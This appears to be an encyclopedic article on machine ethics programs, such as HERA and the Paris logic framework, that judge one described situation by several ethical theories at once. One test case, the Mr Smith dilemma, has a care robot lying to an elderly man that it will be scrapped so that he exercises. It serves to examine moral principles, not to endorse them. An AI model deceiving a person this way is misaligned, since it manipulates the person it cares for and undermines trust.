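# Machine ethics reasoners that apply several ethical theories side by side

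## What a multi-theory ethical reasoner is

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to build moral judgement into programs and robots. Many of its programs follow a single moral theory, but a smaller group applies several theories to the same situation. The programmer describes the situation once, and separate pieces of code, called modules, each apply a rule from a different theory to that description. A programmer can add, remove or replace a module without changing the rest. For each available action, a module returns a verdict of "permissible", "forbidden" or "not applicable".

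In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel use a trolley problem to try out HERA, their software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". A runaway trolley is about to run over five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. Their description of the case contains two actions (throw the switch, refrain), two possible consequences (the one dies, the five die) and the causal links between them. It also includes a number for how good or bad each consequence is and the bystander's intention, which is to save the five, but it doesn't specify which action is right.

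Three modules then run on this description. All three permit throwing the switch, but they give different results for refraining. The utilitarian module forbids it, because five deaths are worse than one. The Pareto module does not trade one person's death against another's, so it permits refraining as well. The double-effect module returns "not applicable", because refraining directly causes nothing in this description.

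### The theories in plain words

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. A computer cannot run a theory directly, so someone must first derive an ethical principle from it, which is a precise rule that sorts the actions in a described situation into permissible and forbidden ones. Modules apply these principles, and two programmers can easily derive different principles from the same theory.

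Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes. It adds up the good and the bad for everyone affected, and the right action is the one with the best total. Intentions and methods don't count, so a utilitarian module will accept nasty means if they lead to the best total.

Duty ethics, or deontology, evaluates an action by whether it follows a rule that binds the person acting. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) use a ban on killing as their example and compare it to the physicians' pledge and the Ten Commandments. A module with that ban would forbid throwing the switch because doing so kills someone, regardless of the five people it would save.

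Immanuel Kant's rule about persons is a more particular duty: never treat a human being merely as a means, but always also as an end. For Kant, a person has worth regardless of what they produce, unlike a tool. The rule is hard to state precisely. Berreby and colleagues encode it so that an action fails whenever it affects somebody and that effect was not the aim. Their version forbids pulling the switch, although Kant's rule might seem to permit it, since the bystander has no use for the person on the sidetrack (the plan would work just as well if the track were empty). They say that theirs is one of many possible translations.

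The principle of double effect, traced to Thomas Aquinas, covers actions with both good and bad effects. It lets a person accept harm as a proportionate side effect, but never intend the harm or use it as a means. In the textbook example, a doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller that could shorten the patient's life, but may not kill one patient to get organs for five others. HERA's module permits diverting the trolley to the sidetrack because the death there does nothing to save the five people on the main track. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, note that many people regard the principle as a hybrid of duty ethics and consequentialism. This seems right, because the principle forbids certain means outright and also weighs outcomes.

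HERA also has a do-no-harm module, which Lindner and colleagues name but don't define in that paper. The rule, in its usual sense, forbids any action that itself causes harm, whatever good it also does. It is stricter than double effect and would forbid pulling the switch.

The Pareto principle comes from economics. In HERA it forbids an action only if some other available action is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Whichever option the bystander chooses, someone dies who would have lived under the other, so the principle permits both. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) remark in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that it is not, strictly speaking, a moral theory.

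The main theory missing from this list is virtue ethics, which judges actions by what a person of good character would do. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no machine that relied on it alone. Zhong and colleagues list several later attempts, but *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of research on aligning AI with human values, still describes it as very difficult to implement. Virtues are traits that an agent shows over time, whereas the modules here judge a single action or plan in a single situation.

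### Programs with one theory, and programs that learn

A multi-theory reasoner is easiest to understand by comparison with JEREMY, an early program that *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism. JEREMY picks the action that gives those affected the greatest net pleasure. Anyone who rejects that standard needs another program, and JEREMY's creators later built one, W.D., around a list of several duties.

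A robot with one ethical code can be much more elaborate than this. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield built to obey Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (do not harm humans, obey them, protect yourself, in that order). Every few seconds, a "consequence engine" predicts the results of the robot's next action. A predicted breach of a law carries a penalty, the heaviest for harm to a human, and the robot changes its goals to avoid it. Like HERA, the robot keeps its model of the world separate from its ethics, but it applies only one ethical code. Nallur adds that the robot's behaviour depends entirely on the penalty numbers, and that a typing error in them could reverse its priorities.

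Berreby and colleagues argue that many earlier logic programs contain hardly any moral reasoning. They cite a program with a rule against intentional killing, in which the programmer had to specify by hand which actions counted as intentional killing. The program did not work this out from causes and effects. As a result, every new scenario or theory needed a new program, and nobody could use such programs to compare theories. A shared causal description is meant to fix this. If the program can derive whether an action kills and whether the killing serves the goal, any module can use the answer.

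Other systems learn their moral judgements from data, which the field calls a bottom-up approach. Writing the theory in is called top-down. MedEthEx, an adviser on medical dilemmas, learned from training cases when one action should take precedence over another, based on how far each satisfies or violates several medical duties. In Nallur's example, a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life, and the program advises the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind because the refusal may not be fully autonomous. Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards and penalties, and adjusts. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed that work in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* and found that researchers most often put the ethics into the reward.

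With learning, the programmer doesn't have to state a full theory, but Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that the machine may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those it trained on. Multi-theory reasoners are at the top-down end. People write the principles and, for the most part, the descriptions too, so an observer can check which condition an action failed. Writing the descriptions takes work, which Lindner and colleagues list as a limitation of HERA and Nallur calls an important concern.

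### Why use several theories

Lindner and colleagues give three reasons for equipping a robot with more than one moral view.

One reason to apply several theories is that people differ in their ethics, so a plan that passes several principles might be acceptable to more people than a plan that passes only one. In the trolley case, this would favour pulling the switch, which all three modules permit, over refraining, which the utilitarian module forbids.

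Disagreement between principles is also useful information. A robot whose modules conflict can signal uncertainty, hesitate, and ask a human what they think is right. A program with one theory has no such signal, since it returns its verdicts on hard and easy cases in the same way. There is some evidence that the signal would appear in the right cases. Lindner and colleagues cite preliminary results from a psychological study by members of their own group, in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult.

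Their remaining reason has more to do with design. Different moral views, loaded into different robots, would give those robots different personalities.

These reasons are practical, and none requires any of the theories to be true. The researchers also treat the underlying claim, that ethical machines need several theories rather than "the right one", as something to investigate. They built a robot, IMMANUEL, partly for that purpose. It explains its verdicts aloud, and they study how people respond.

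In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues at Manchester (2023) observe that philosophers have not agreed on a correct theory, that most people do not consciously decide by one, and that it is not the researchers' place to choose one for machines. According to the 2025 value-alignment survey, researchers also commonly use several theories so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another. It is harder to say whether using several theories spares a designer from having to choose one.

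### Where the systems came from

The idea goes back at least to *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (2007). Ganascia used a kind of logic that allows rules to have exceptions, to see what rival ethical systems look like as logic programs. The test case was an old dispute between Kant and the French writer Benjamin Constant about whether you may lie if you are hiding a friend in your home and people who want to kill your friend ask you where your friend is.

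Ganascia wrote three programs that decide whether an agent should lie to save a friend from murder. In the Aristotelian one, the agent compares the worst consequences of each action and picks the least unjust. Given only the rules that lying and murder are both bad, this program produced as many solutions in which the agent lies as solutions in which it tells the truth. It chose lying only after Ganascia added an explicit rule that lying is better than murder. The Kantian program tests whether everyone could adopt the same rule of conduct. If everyone had a right to lie, nobody could trust anybody, so the agent must tell the truth and the friend dies. The third program follows Constant, who held that a specific principle can override a general one and that one does not owe the truth to someone who doesn't deserve it. All of its solutions were lies, and Ganascia did not have to rank lying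 against denouncing a friend.

Ganascia's program compared theories on the same case, but did not yet apply them to the same description of it. To move from Kant's theory to Constant's, Ganascia had to change how the program represented speech. Kant treats a statement as a public act with a speaker but no particular listener, while Constant's principle requires a listener who does or doesn't deserve the truth.

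At a conference in 2015, the Paris researchers Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia presented *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, whose stated aim was to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. Their 2017 framework has four layers. The first tracks events and their effects, using a logic called the event calculus, and the second traces what caused what. Neither contains any ethics. The third is a theory of the Good, which defines which outcomes are valuable, and the fourth is a theory of the Right, which defines which actions are permissible. Berreby and colleagues wrote eight theories of the Right and ran all of them on a doctor's choice between three risky treatments. A 2021 version named ACE handles multiple actions and omissions, and *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) concentrates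 on the causal layer.

HERA also appeared in 2017, from Lindner and Nebel at Freiburg and Bentzen at the Technical University of Denmark. It has the same basic design as the Paris framework, but its builders designed it for robots that talk to people. Its causal descriptions are simpler networks of true-or-false variables that do not represent time.

Kolker and colleagues in the Manchester group wrote in 2023 that HERA lets a user compare the recommendations of many theories but does not combine them. Their own program combines them using hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It judges a choice by whether, looking back from each possible outcome, the choice could still be defended given what was known at the time. They tested the program on an automated library with a utilitarian and a duty-based theory, first separately and then together. A follow-up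 paper, *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), extended the method from single decisions to sequences of actions and tested it on the case of a diabetic who could steal a neighbour's insulin.

The best count of such systems is now six years old. Tolmeijer and colleagues classified 49 papers on implemented or implementable ethical machines. About half drew on a single type of theory. Twelve combined two or more, and another four offered a configurable framework that leaves the choice of theory to the user. Together these sixteen papers make up roughly a third of the total, but that overstates how common multi-theory reasoners are, because in seven of the twelve combinations one theory dominates. For example, a program may follow rules and turn to utility only when the rules conflict. Excluding those seven leaves nine candidates, among them Ganascia's programs,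 the 2017 Paris framework and HERA. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no sign that combined systems were becoming more frequent, which surprised them because people in the field had often called for such systems.

Later surveys don't update the figure. Vishwanath and colleagues classify each paper by the theory that most influences its learning algorithm, which largely hides mixtures of theories. Zhong and colleagues aim for a representative survey, not a complete one, so their table can't be used to calculate a share, though it lists the 2017 Paris framework under six different principles.

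## Describing a situation so that every theory can judge it

A shared description must contain every fact that any module needs, and it should leave the verdict open. HERA and the Paris framework both base it on causes and effects, because most of the theories depend on what an action brings about.

### HERA's causal agency model

Lindner and colleagues call HERA's description of a situation a causal agency model. They adapted it from the causal networks of the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern. A model consists of actions, options, consequences, structural equations, utilities and intentions, and a model of the trolley case needs very little of each.

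The actions are "throw" and "refrain", each represented by a true-or-false variable. An option sets exactly one action to true. Refraining has its own variable because, in a case with three or more options, ruling out one action would not tell you which one the agent took.

The consequences are "the one dies" and "the five die". Each consequence has a structural equation, a rule that fixes whether it occurs, given the actions and the other consequences:

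- the one dies := throw
- the five die := not throw

The sign ":=" means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is, and that the right side determines the left.

A utility is a whole number that measures how good or bad something is. Here the death of the one has a utility of −1 and the death of the five has −5, while their survival has +1 and +5 respectively. The utility of several things together is the sum of their utilities. An action can also have a utility of its own, apart from its results, but neither action has one in this model.

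Finally, each action has a set of intentions. For throwing, the set contains the throw itself and "the five do not die". HERA requires the set to be consistent and to include the action, and any consequences in the set must be ones that the action influences. Within those limits the modeller decides what the agent intends, so the death of the one is unintended only because the modeller left it out.

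To find out what happens under an option, the program sets the action variables, works out the consequences that depend only on them, then works out the consequences that depend on those, and so on. This procedure fails if a consequence depends on itself, even indirectly. Suppose an alarm rings if and only if a guard is awake, and the guard is awake if and only if the alarm rings. The equations would hold whether both were true or both were false. HERA therefore allows no causal loops.

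### What counts as a cause

A utilitarian module only needs the facts that hold under each option, but other modules need information about what the agent caused. HERA computes this using interventions. An intervention sets a variable to true or false, overriding its equation, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

A but-for cause is something that happened and that the effect would not have happened without. HERA tests for one by checking that the cause and effect both hold, reversing the cause by an intervention, and checking whether the effect disappears. If it does, HERA counts the effect as a "direct consequence" of the cause, however many steps lie between them.

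The 2017 definition of an intervention contains a slip. Read literally, it leaves every variable outside the intervention at its old value, so no effect could disappear and nothing would cause anything else. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, give the workable version, in which the other variables follow their equations again.

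In the trolley model, throwing the switch is a but-for cause of the one death, but refraining is not a but-for cause of the five deaths. The equation for the five deaths contains "not throw" but not "refrain", so if "refrain" is forced to be false while "throw" stays false, the five still die. Lindner and colleagues want this result because they hold that refraining may let harm happen but never directly causes it.

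Philosophers disagree about whether letting people die differs morally from killing them. With the equation "the five die := refrain", the same test would make refraining a cause of five deaths. Both equations predict the same deaths under both options, so neither fits the facts better, and by choosing one the modeller takes a side in the moral dispute before any module runs.

### The sinking boat and Mr Smith

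In the boat dilemma, an overloaded boat is about to sink with four people at risk. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, the other three will live. Two consequences were enough for the trolley, but they would misdescribe this case, because the biggest person dies either way. Lindner and colleagues use three:

- the boat sinks := not throw
- the biggest person dies := throw, or the boat sinks
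- the other three die := the boat sinks

The biggest person's death has a utility of −1 and their survival +1, while the death of the other three has a utility of −3 and their survival +3. The sinking has no utility of its own. In throwing the biggest person overboard, the crew intends that the other three not die.

The but-for test gives an odd result here. Suppose the crew throw the biggest person overboard and that person dies. Had they not, the boat would have sunk and the person would have died anyway, so the throw is not a but-for cause of the death.

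The third dilemma is about a care robot whose task is to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise and eat well. Mr Smith is very unmotivated, so the robot says that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails. This is a lie, but it works. The model is a single chain:

- Mr Smith has a false belief := lie
- Mr Smith is motivated := Mr Smith has a false belief
- Mr Smith exercises := Mr Smith is motivated
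- Mr Smith is healthy := Mr Smith exercises

Health has a utility of +5 and ill health −5, and health is the only consequence the robot intends. Lindner and colleagues offer two ways to represent the badness of lying. A consequentialist, for whom only results make an action wrong, can assign −1 to the resulting false belief, while a duty ethicist can assign −1 to the act of lying. The choice of which variable gets the number therefore depends on a moral theory.

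The chain also shows how HERA detects a bad means. The false belief has a value of −1, and if an intervention removes that belief, the motivation, the exercise and the health all disappear, so the false belief is a cause of the good result. In the trolley model, the five survive even if an intervention keeps the one person alive, so that person's death is not a cause of their survival. The double-effect module depends on this difference.

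### The Paris design

In the four-layer framework of Berreby and colleagues, the action model takes the actions performed and produces an event trace, a record of what happens and what is true at each moment. The causal model then uses the event trace to produce a causal trace, a record of what led to what. Every theory of the Right uses the causal trace, and some also need the values that the theory of the Good assigns to events.

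The action model runs on the event calculus, which describes the world with events and fluents. Fluents are properties that can change over time, such as "the train is on section 2". An event has preconditions, which must hold before it can occur, and effects, which make fluents true or false. Actions also need an agent to perform them, whereas automatic events occur once their preconditions hold. Most fluents stay true until an event makes them false.

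In the trolley program that Berreby and colleagues published in 2015, the train starts on section 0 of the main track. Five people are on section 4 of that track, and one person is on section 3 of the side track. If the agent throws the switch at time 0, the train moves to the start of the side track. It advances one section at each of times 1, 2 and 3, and hits the person at time 4.

The program then connects these steps into a causal chain. An event causes a fluent if it makes the fluent true, and a fluent causes an event if it is one of the event's preconditions, provided that the event occurs and the fluent holds. The chain runs from the switch, through each position of the train, to the crash and the death. In HERA's model the programmer writes "the one dies := throw", but here the programmer describes only what switches, trains and crashes do, and the program derives that throwing the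 switch kills someone.

A cruder program might list death as a built-in effect of pulling the lever. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* argues that this makes pulling a lever much like shooting someone. HERA's equation is just as short, but HERA can still value the act and the death separately. Another program might take the shortcut of comparing the world before and after and attributing every change to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the people before the trolley arrived, that program would attribute the death to the bystander.

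Prevention needs a separate rule because a prevented event never occurs. In the 2015 program, one event prevents another if the first removes a precondition somewhere along the path to the second, the other preconditions hold, and the second never occurs. By this rule, throwing the switch prevents the crash with the five people.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, add a distinction for outcomes that depend on somebody else's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. The corresponding terms for avoided outcomes are "prevents" for automatic events and "excludes" for choices. They also treat omissions as events. An agent omits an action by not performing it when it was possible, and the omission has the opposite causal effects to the action. For example,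 leaving a light on counts as causing it to stay on. This differs from HERA's account of what refraining causes.

The 2018 program can also test a causal link by simulating other choices. For instance, it checks whether the outcome would have occurred without the agent's choice, whether another choice could have produced it, and whether anyone could still have stopped it afterwards. The results can raise or lower the agent's responsibility without removing the causal link.

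### How the Paris framework weighs events

The theory of the Good can be based on values or on rights. In a values-based theory, an event is good if it displays a value such as helpfulness, bad if it displays the opposite, and neutral otherwise. In a rights-based theory, an event that involves people is bad if it violates the right in question and good if it does not.

Berreby and colleagues give each event a numerical weight. For each good or bad aspect of the event, they multiply the number of people affected, a weight for the group those people belong to, and a weight for the value or right at stake. They then add up the products for the good aspects and subtract those for the bad ones. A modeller could use the group weights to count children for more than adults, and the value weights to rank the right to life above the right to property.

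In their medical example, this layer changes the total for a treatment called Alpha, even though the causal trace stays the same. Of 100 patients who receive Alpha, 15 recover, 20 die and 65 stay as they were. The example sets all group and value weights to 1. If the Good is helpfulness, the total is 15 − 20 = −5. If it is respect for the right to life, the 65 unchanged patients also count as good, because nobody violated their right, and the total becomes 15 + 65 − 20 = 60.

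### Which principles use which inputs

The modules use different parts of a description. The table covers five of HERA's principles. It combines definitions from Lindner and colleagues, Lindner and Bentzen, and *Machine Ethics*, the University of Edinburgh's 2024 course slides that teach students to use HERA.

| Principle in HERA | Utilities | What the action causes | Intentions or goals | Who is affected | Other options |
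|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes, added up | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pareto | Only whether each consequence is good or bad | No | No | No | Yes |
| Do no harm | Only whether a consequence is bad | Yes | No | No | No |
| Double effect | Yes, including the action's own | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kant's rule about persons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and whether for better or worse | No |

HERA's utilitarian module doesn't use causes because it adds up everything that is true under an option, whoever caused it. The Paris version of act utilitarianism adds up only the events that the action leads to, so it needs the causal trace. The Paris framework also has inputs with no counterpart in the table. Its code-of-conduct module needs a list of forbidden outcomes, and its rule-utilitarian module needs a list of moral rules and the actions that fall under each. Its double-effect module has no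 separate entry for intentions because Berreby and colleagues treat using something as a means as equivalent to intending it.

Kant's rule doesn't fit the causal agency model described above. In 2017 Lindner and colleagues noted that their models could not represent the people involved, which matters for any principle that asks whether someone who is harmed also benefits. Lindner and Bentzen therefore introduced a second kind of model, which drops the utilities and replaces the intentions with goals. It also lists the moral patients, meaning the people whose treatment matters, and which actions and consequences affect each of them, for better or worse. Background variables record facts outside the agent's control, such as whether a light bulb is broken.

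In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. In the equations, the flowers make Alice happy and Alice's happiness makes Celia happy. Other entries specify that each woman's happiness affects her positively and that Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness. The utilitarian module could use the equations but would have no numbers to add up. So the theories in HERA share only the actions, the consequences and the equations, and each theory's remaining inputs have to be supplied separately.

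*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) criticises the list of who is affected as informal and subjective. The criticism is fair, since HERA has no test for whether an event affects someone, so the modeller enters the answer. The list also leaves out people the agent does not realise it is affecting, whom Lindner and Bentzen say it need not consider.

### Models built by hand

People write these models before the program runs. Nallur points out that an agent using HERA can't revise its causal network when it meets new information or a new environment. A model that looks right can also go badly wrong.

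Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report a case from Juno, their re-implementation of HERA. They modelled a smart home with a fire and no daylight. Turning on the lights lets people see, and if they can see, an evacuation attempt gets them to safety. Safety has a utility of +10, and having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity. The double-effect module did not permit the evacuation because having the lights on was a very slightly bad means to a good result, and the principle forbids bad means, however slight.

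Nobody noticed the problem while writing the model. Dennis and Fisher argue from this case that asking the people concerned to approve a model isn't enough, because many people might also have missed the problem, particularly those not trained to think through the consequences of such reasoning systems. Juno's developers couldn't agree on a fix at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making electricity use a separate consequence of the lights being on, rather than a step on the way to safety. This fix moves a single −1, which would change whether the house tries to evacuate. They also recommend checking such systems against scenarios with a clear right answer, such as a fire, when the house should always evacuate, day or night.

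The Paris style also allows mistakes. In the 2015 trolley trace, the switch and the train's ordinary run along the main track both occur at time 0, so at time 1 the train is on both tracks, until the program drops the train's next run along the main one.

### Outcomes with two sufficient causes

But-for causation fails when an outcome would have happened anyway. Lindner and Bentzen give the example of an agent who shoots someone already dying of poison. The shot is not a but-for cause of the death, because without it the poison would have killed the victim. Their definition allows only single causes, so it can't identify "the shot or the poison" as the cause either. They accept this limitation because their examples don't need anything more complicated.

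*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* gives a more realistic example. Two factories, one making speakers and the other life-saving medicines, discharge wastewater into a lake that supplies a village. The plant that normally cleans the medicine factory's water has broken down, so either discharge alone is enough to cut off the village's drinking water. If both factories start production, then under the but-for test neither caused the village to lose its water, because the other's discharge would have cut it off anyway.

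The paper replaces but-for causation with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without it. If both factories discharge at once, both are causes. If the speaker factory discharges first and does the damage, it alone is the cause.

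In the boat model, throwing the biggest person overboard is enough for that person's death, so it would count as a cause under the NESS test. A do-no-harm module would then object to the throw, although it has no objection under the but-for test. Halpern's more elaborate definition deals with many such cases. Lindner and colleagues mention it but leave it out of HERA, and the NESS paper rejects it because it sometimes relies on imagined situations that break the model's own equations.

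The Paris programs of 2015 and 2017 already avoided the simplest failures because they follow the causal links that actually occurred. In the 2015 paper's example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle that Billy would have shattered if she had not. Suzy's throw fails a but-for test of causation because the bottle would have broken anyway, but the causal trace still runs from her throw to the broken glass.

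### The HERA software

HERA is available as a free Python package called "ethics". A model is a short text file that lists the actions, consequences, equations and other inputs. The user loads the file, selects an action, and asks whether a principle permits that action or whether some logical formula holds. Checking formulas helps the user find out why a model behaves strangely.

The package has not changed for seven years. piwheels' *ethics* page lists more than a hundred releases, from version 0.5.1 on April 3, 2017 to version 0.22.3 on October 4, 2019. At the end of November 2026, 0.22.3 was still the current release on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, and the package's page there had no project description.

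The Edinburgh slides direct students to GitHub instead, where the HERA project maintains Python and Prolog versions. The slides list four tutorials, on utility-based models, Kantian models, moral planning and explanations. The exercises include modelling two of Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian cases.

The Paris researchers have also published the code for their 2015 trolley program on the *Software* page of ETHICAA, a French research project on ethical agents. The program needs Unix and version 3 of the logic solver Clingo.

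## Turning each theory into a test

A module must test each action against a condition that is true or false given the description of the situation. Whoever writes this condition has to settle details that the philosophers left open, and small choices can reverse a verdict.

### HERA's principles

Lindner and colleagues define three principles in full. In the formulas below, a and b are available actions and u is utility. The "facts under a" are the consequences that occur if the agent does a, together with the negations of those that do not occur.

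The utilitarian principle permits a if and only if:

- u(facts under a) ≥ u(facts under b), for every available action b

The principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total. In the trolley case, throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the principle forbids refraining. If two actions tie for the highest total, it permits both.

The Pareto principle depends on a relation called dominance. A fact is good if its utility is above zero and bad if its utility is below zero. Action a dominates action b if and only if three conditions hold:

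1. Every good fact under b is also a fact under a.
2. There is a good fact under a that does not hold under b, or a bad fact under b that does not hold under a.
3. Every bad fact under a is also a fact under b.

The principle permits an action if no available action dominates it. In the trolley case, condition 1 fails in both directions, because each option saves someone who dies under the other. The number of people doesn't matter, so the result would be the same with five thousand on the main track.

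Economists usually apply the Pareto test to people, counting a change as an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The 2017 HERA models contain no people, so HERA compares the listed consequences instead, and the verdict can depend on how the modeller divides them up. For example, the modeller might list "someone dies" and "more than one person dies". Someone dies whatever the bystander does, but more than one person dies only if the bystander refrains. Throwing the switch now dominates refraining, so the Pareto principle forbids refraining, although the situation itself has not changed.

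The principle of double effect permits a if and only if five conditions hold:

1. u(a) ≥ 0. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. u(c) > 0 for at least one intended consequence c. The agent intends something good.
4. No consequence c with u(c) < 0 is a but-for cause of a consequence d with u(d) > 0. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
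5. u(direct consequences of a) > 0. The good that the action causes outweighs the bad.

Throwing the switch meets all five conditions. The act is neutral, the only intended consequence is that the five people do not die, and the one death does not cause their survival. The total is −1 + 5 = 4, counting −1 for the death and +5 for the deaths prevented. Read literally, however, the paper's definition of a direct consequence covers only things that happen. That would exclude the prevented deaths, leaving a total of −1 and forbidding the throw, so the paper's verdict that the throw is permissible requires a wider reading of the definition.

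Condition 4 is stricter than the everyday idea of a means, because it covers any good result, even one the agent didn't plan. Suppose surgeons use the organs of the person on the sidetrack to save a patient the bystander has never heard of. If the model includes this, a bad consequence causes a good one, and the module forbids throwing the switch.

Applied strictly, the five conditions would forbid refraining in HERA's trolley model. Refraining has no direct consequences there, so its total is zero and it fails condition 5. Lindner and colleagues instead return "not applicable" because they think it makes no sense to apply the principle to something that causes nothing.

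HERA's do-no-harm principle forbids an action if it causes any bad consequence. According to the University of Edinburgh slides, an agent who does nothing always passes, because HERA treats inaction as neutral and gives it no effects.

### The eight Paris modules

Berreby and colleagues write their modules the other way round, as conditions for forbidding an action. If a module can't show that an action is forbidden, it permits the action, so gaps in the description tend to make actions permissible. In the table, W(a) is the sum of the weights that the theory of the Good assigns to the events action a leads to.

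| Module | Forbids action a if | Uses the other actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Purely detrimental actions | a leads to at least one bad event and no good ones | No |
| Least bad consequence | the worst event that a leads to weighs less than the worst event of some other action | Yes |
| Benefits versus costs | W(a) < 0 | No |
| Act utilitarianism | W(a) < W(b) for some other action b | Yes |
| Rule utilitarianism | a falls under a rule, and the sum of W over all the actions under that rule is below zero | Yes |
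| Code of conduct | a leads to something the code prohibits, such as a killing | No |
| Kant's rule about persons | a leads to an event that involves someone and is not an aim of a | No |
| Double effect | a is itself bad, or leads to a bad event that leads to a good one, or W(a) < 0 | No |

Berreby and colleagues intend the first module as a supplement to the others, since hardly any theory would permit an action that does only harm. The second suits an agent who doesn't know how things will turn out and prepares for bad luck. It evaluates each event separately, so its result depends on how the programmer groups the harm. Twenty deaths weigh −20 if the programmer records them as one event, but the worst event weighs only −1 if each death is recorded separately.

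The benefits-versus-costs module permits any action that does no net harm, even if an alternative is much better, whereas act utilitarianism permits only the best action.

Berreby and colleagues describe rule utilitarianism as the theory that people should adopt the moral rules that would have the best overall consequences if everyone followed them. The code applies a weaker test. It adds up the weights of all the actions under a rule and checks that the sum isn't negative, without comparing that rule with any other. In their medical example, the three treatments fall under a single rule, "uncertain cures", and have totals of −5, +5 and +20. The sum is +20, so the module permits all three, including the one that kills more patients than it cures.

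The last condition of the printed double-effect module misnames the "benCosts" module as "benefitsCosts". A program copied from the paper would never apply that condition, so it would permit the treatment with the total of −5. The paper's results list that treatment as forbidden, so the researchers must have run a corrected version.

### Tests that compare and tests that judge an action alone

Berreby and colleagues divide their modules into those that evaluate an action relative to every other possible action and those that evaluate it independently. Least bad consequence, act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism are relative, and the other five modules are independent. In HERA, the utilitarian and Pareto principles are relative, while double effect, do-no-harm and the basic version of Kant's rule are independent.

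A relative test can permit more than one action, although they say it leaves exactly one. Their act-utilitarian code permits every action that ties for the highest total, and their rule-utilitarian code, as they point out, permits or forbids all the actions under a rule together.

The division affects whether a theory can forbid every available action. Act utilitarianism and HERA's Pareto principle always permit at least one, because some action must have the highest total and some action must be undominated. An independent test can forbid them all. In the medical example, the Paris code of conduct forbids all three treatments because each kills someone, so the doctor gets no guidance on which to choose.

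Independent tests also ignore better alternatives. Suppose the bystander at the switch could instead pull an emergency brake that saves all six people. HERA's utilitarian and Pareto principles would then forbid throwing the switch. Its double-effect principle would still permit it, though it's hard to call the one person's death proportionate when the brake would save everyone. Throwing the switch still passes because its intention, causes and total of 4 haven't changed, and condition 5 weighs an action's good effects only against its own bad ones.

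### Kant's rule about persons in HERA

Kant called his supreme moral rule the categorical imperative and stated it in several ways. *Never Merely as a Means* explains that the second formulation, which is about persons, contains a positive obligation, always to use humanity as an end, and a negative one, never to use it merely as a means. The rule still allows using people as means, as a passenger uses a taxi driver. To encode it, a programmer has to define both "as a means" and "as an end".

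As Lindner and Bentzen paraphrase the rule, an agent that treats someone as a means must also treat them as an end. This covers people the action helps, people it harms, and the agent itself.

They define these terms on HERA's second kind of model, the Kantian causal agency model, which includes goals and moral patients. Its "affect relation" lists who is affected and how, using triples such as (survives, Bob, +), which means that survival affects Bob positively. In their introductory example, someone presses a light switch to read a book. If the bulb works, the light comes on and the person can read. Being able to read is the person's goal and affects them positively, so the person treats themselves as an end.

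Suppose that the agent does action a, that p is a moral patient, and that "causes" means "is a but-for cause of". The definitions are then:

- **As an end:** at least one goal of a affects p positively, and no goal of a affects p negatively.
- **As a means, Reading 1:** a causes something that affects p and that also causes a goal of a.
- **As a means, Reading 2:** a causes something that affects p.
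- **The rule:** a is permissible if and only if the agent treats as an end every patient whom the agent treats as a means.

An action counts as its own cause here, so the definitions also cover people whom the action affects directly. Everyone who is a means under Reading 1 is also a means under Reading 2, but not the other way round.

The two readings give different verdicts on the trolley case. In Lindner and Bentzen's model, the goal of pulling the lever is that the five people on the main track survive. If the sixth person survived on the sidetrack after the agent pulled the lever, the five would still live. The sixth person's death therefore doesn't cause the goal, so the sixth person is not a means under Reading 1, and the agent may pull the lever. Under Reading 2, the sixth person is a means because pulling the lever causes a death that affects them. No goal benefits them, so the rule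 forbids pulling the lever. In the conference version of the paper, Lindner and Bentzen add that refraining is permissible under both readings.

They think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by treating someone as a means, and Reading 2 is closer to what some people expect from a Kantian. They leave the choice to the modeller.

The Kantian model contains no utilities, so Reading 1 sets no limit on the size of a side effect, a consequence they don't discuss. In a reversed trolley case, the agent pulls the lever to save one person and the trolley kills five others. The five deaths do not cause the one person's survival, so Reading 1 permits this too. HERA's double-effect principle would forbid it under condition 5.

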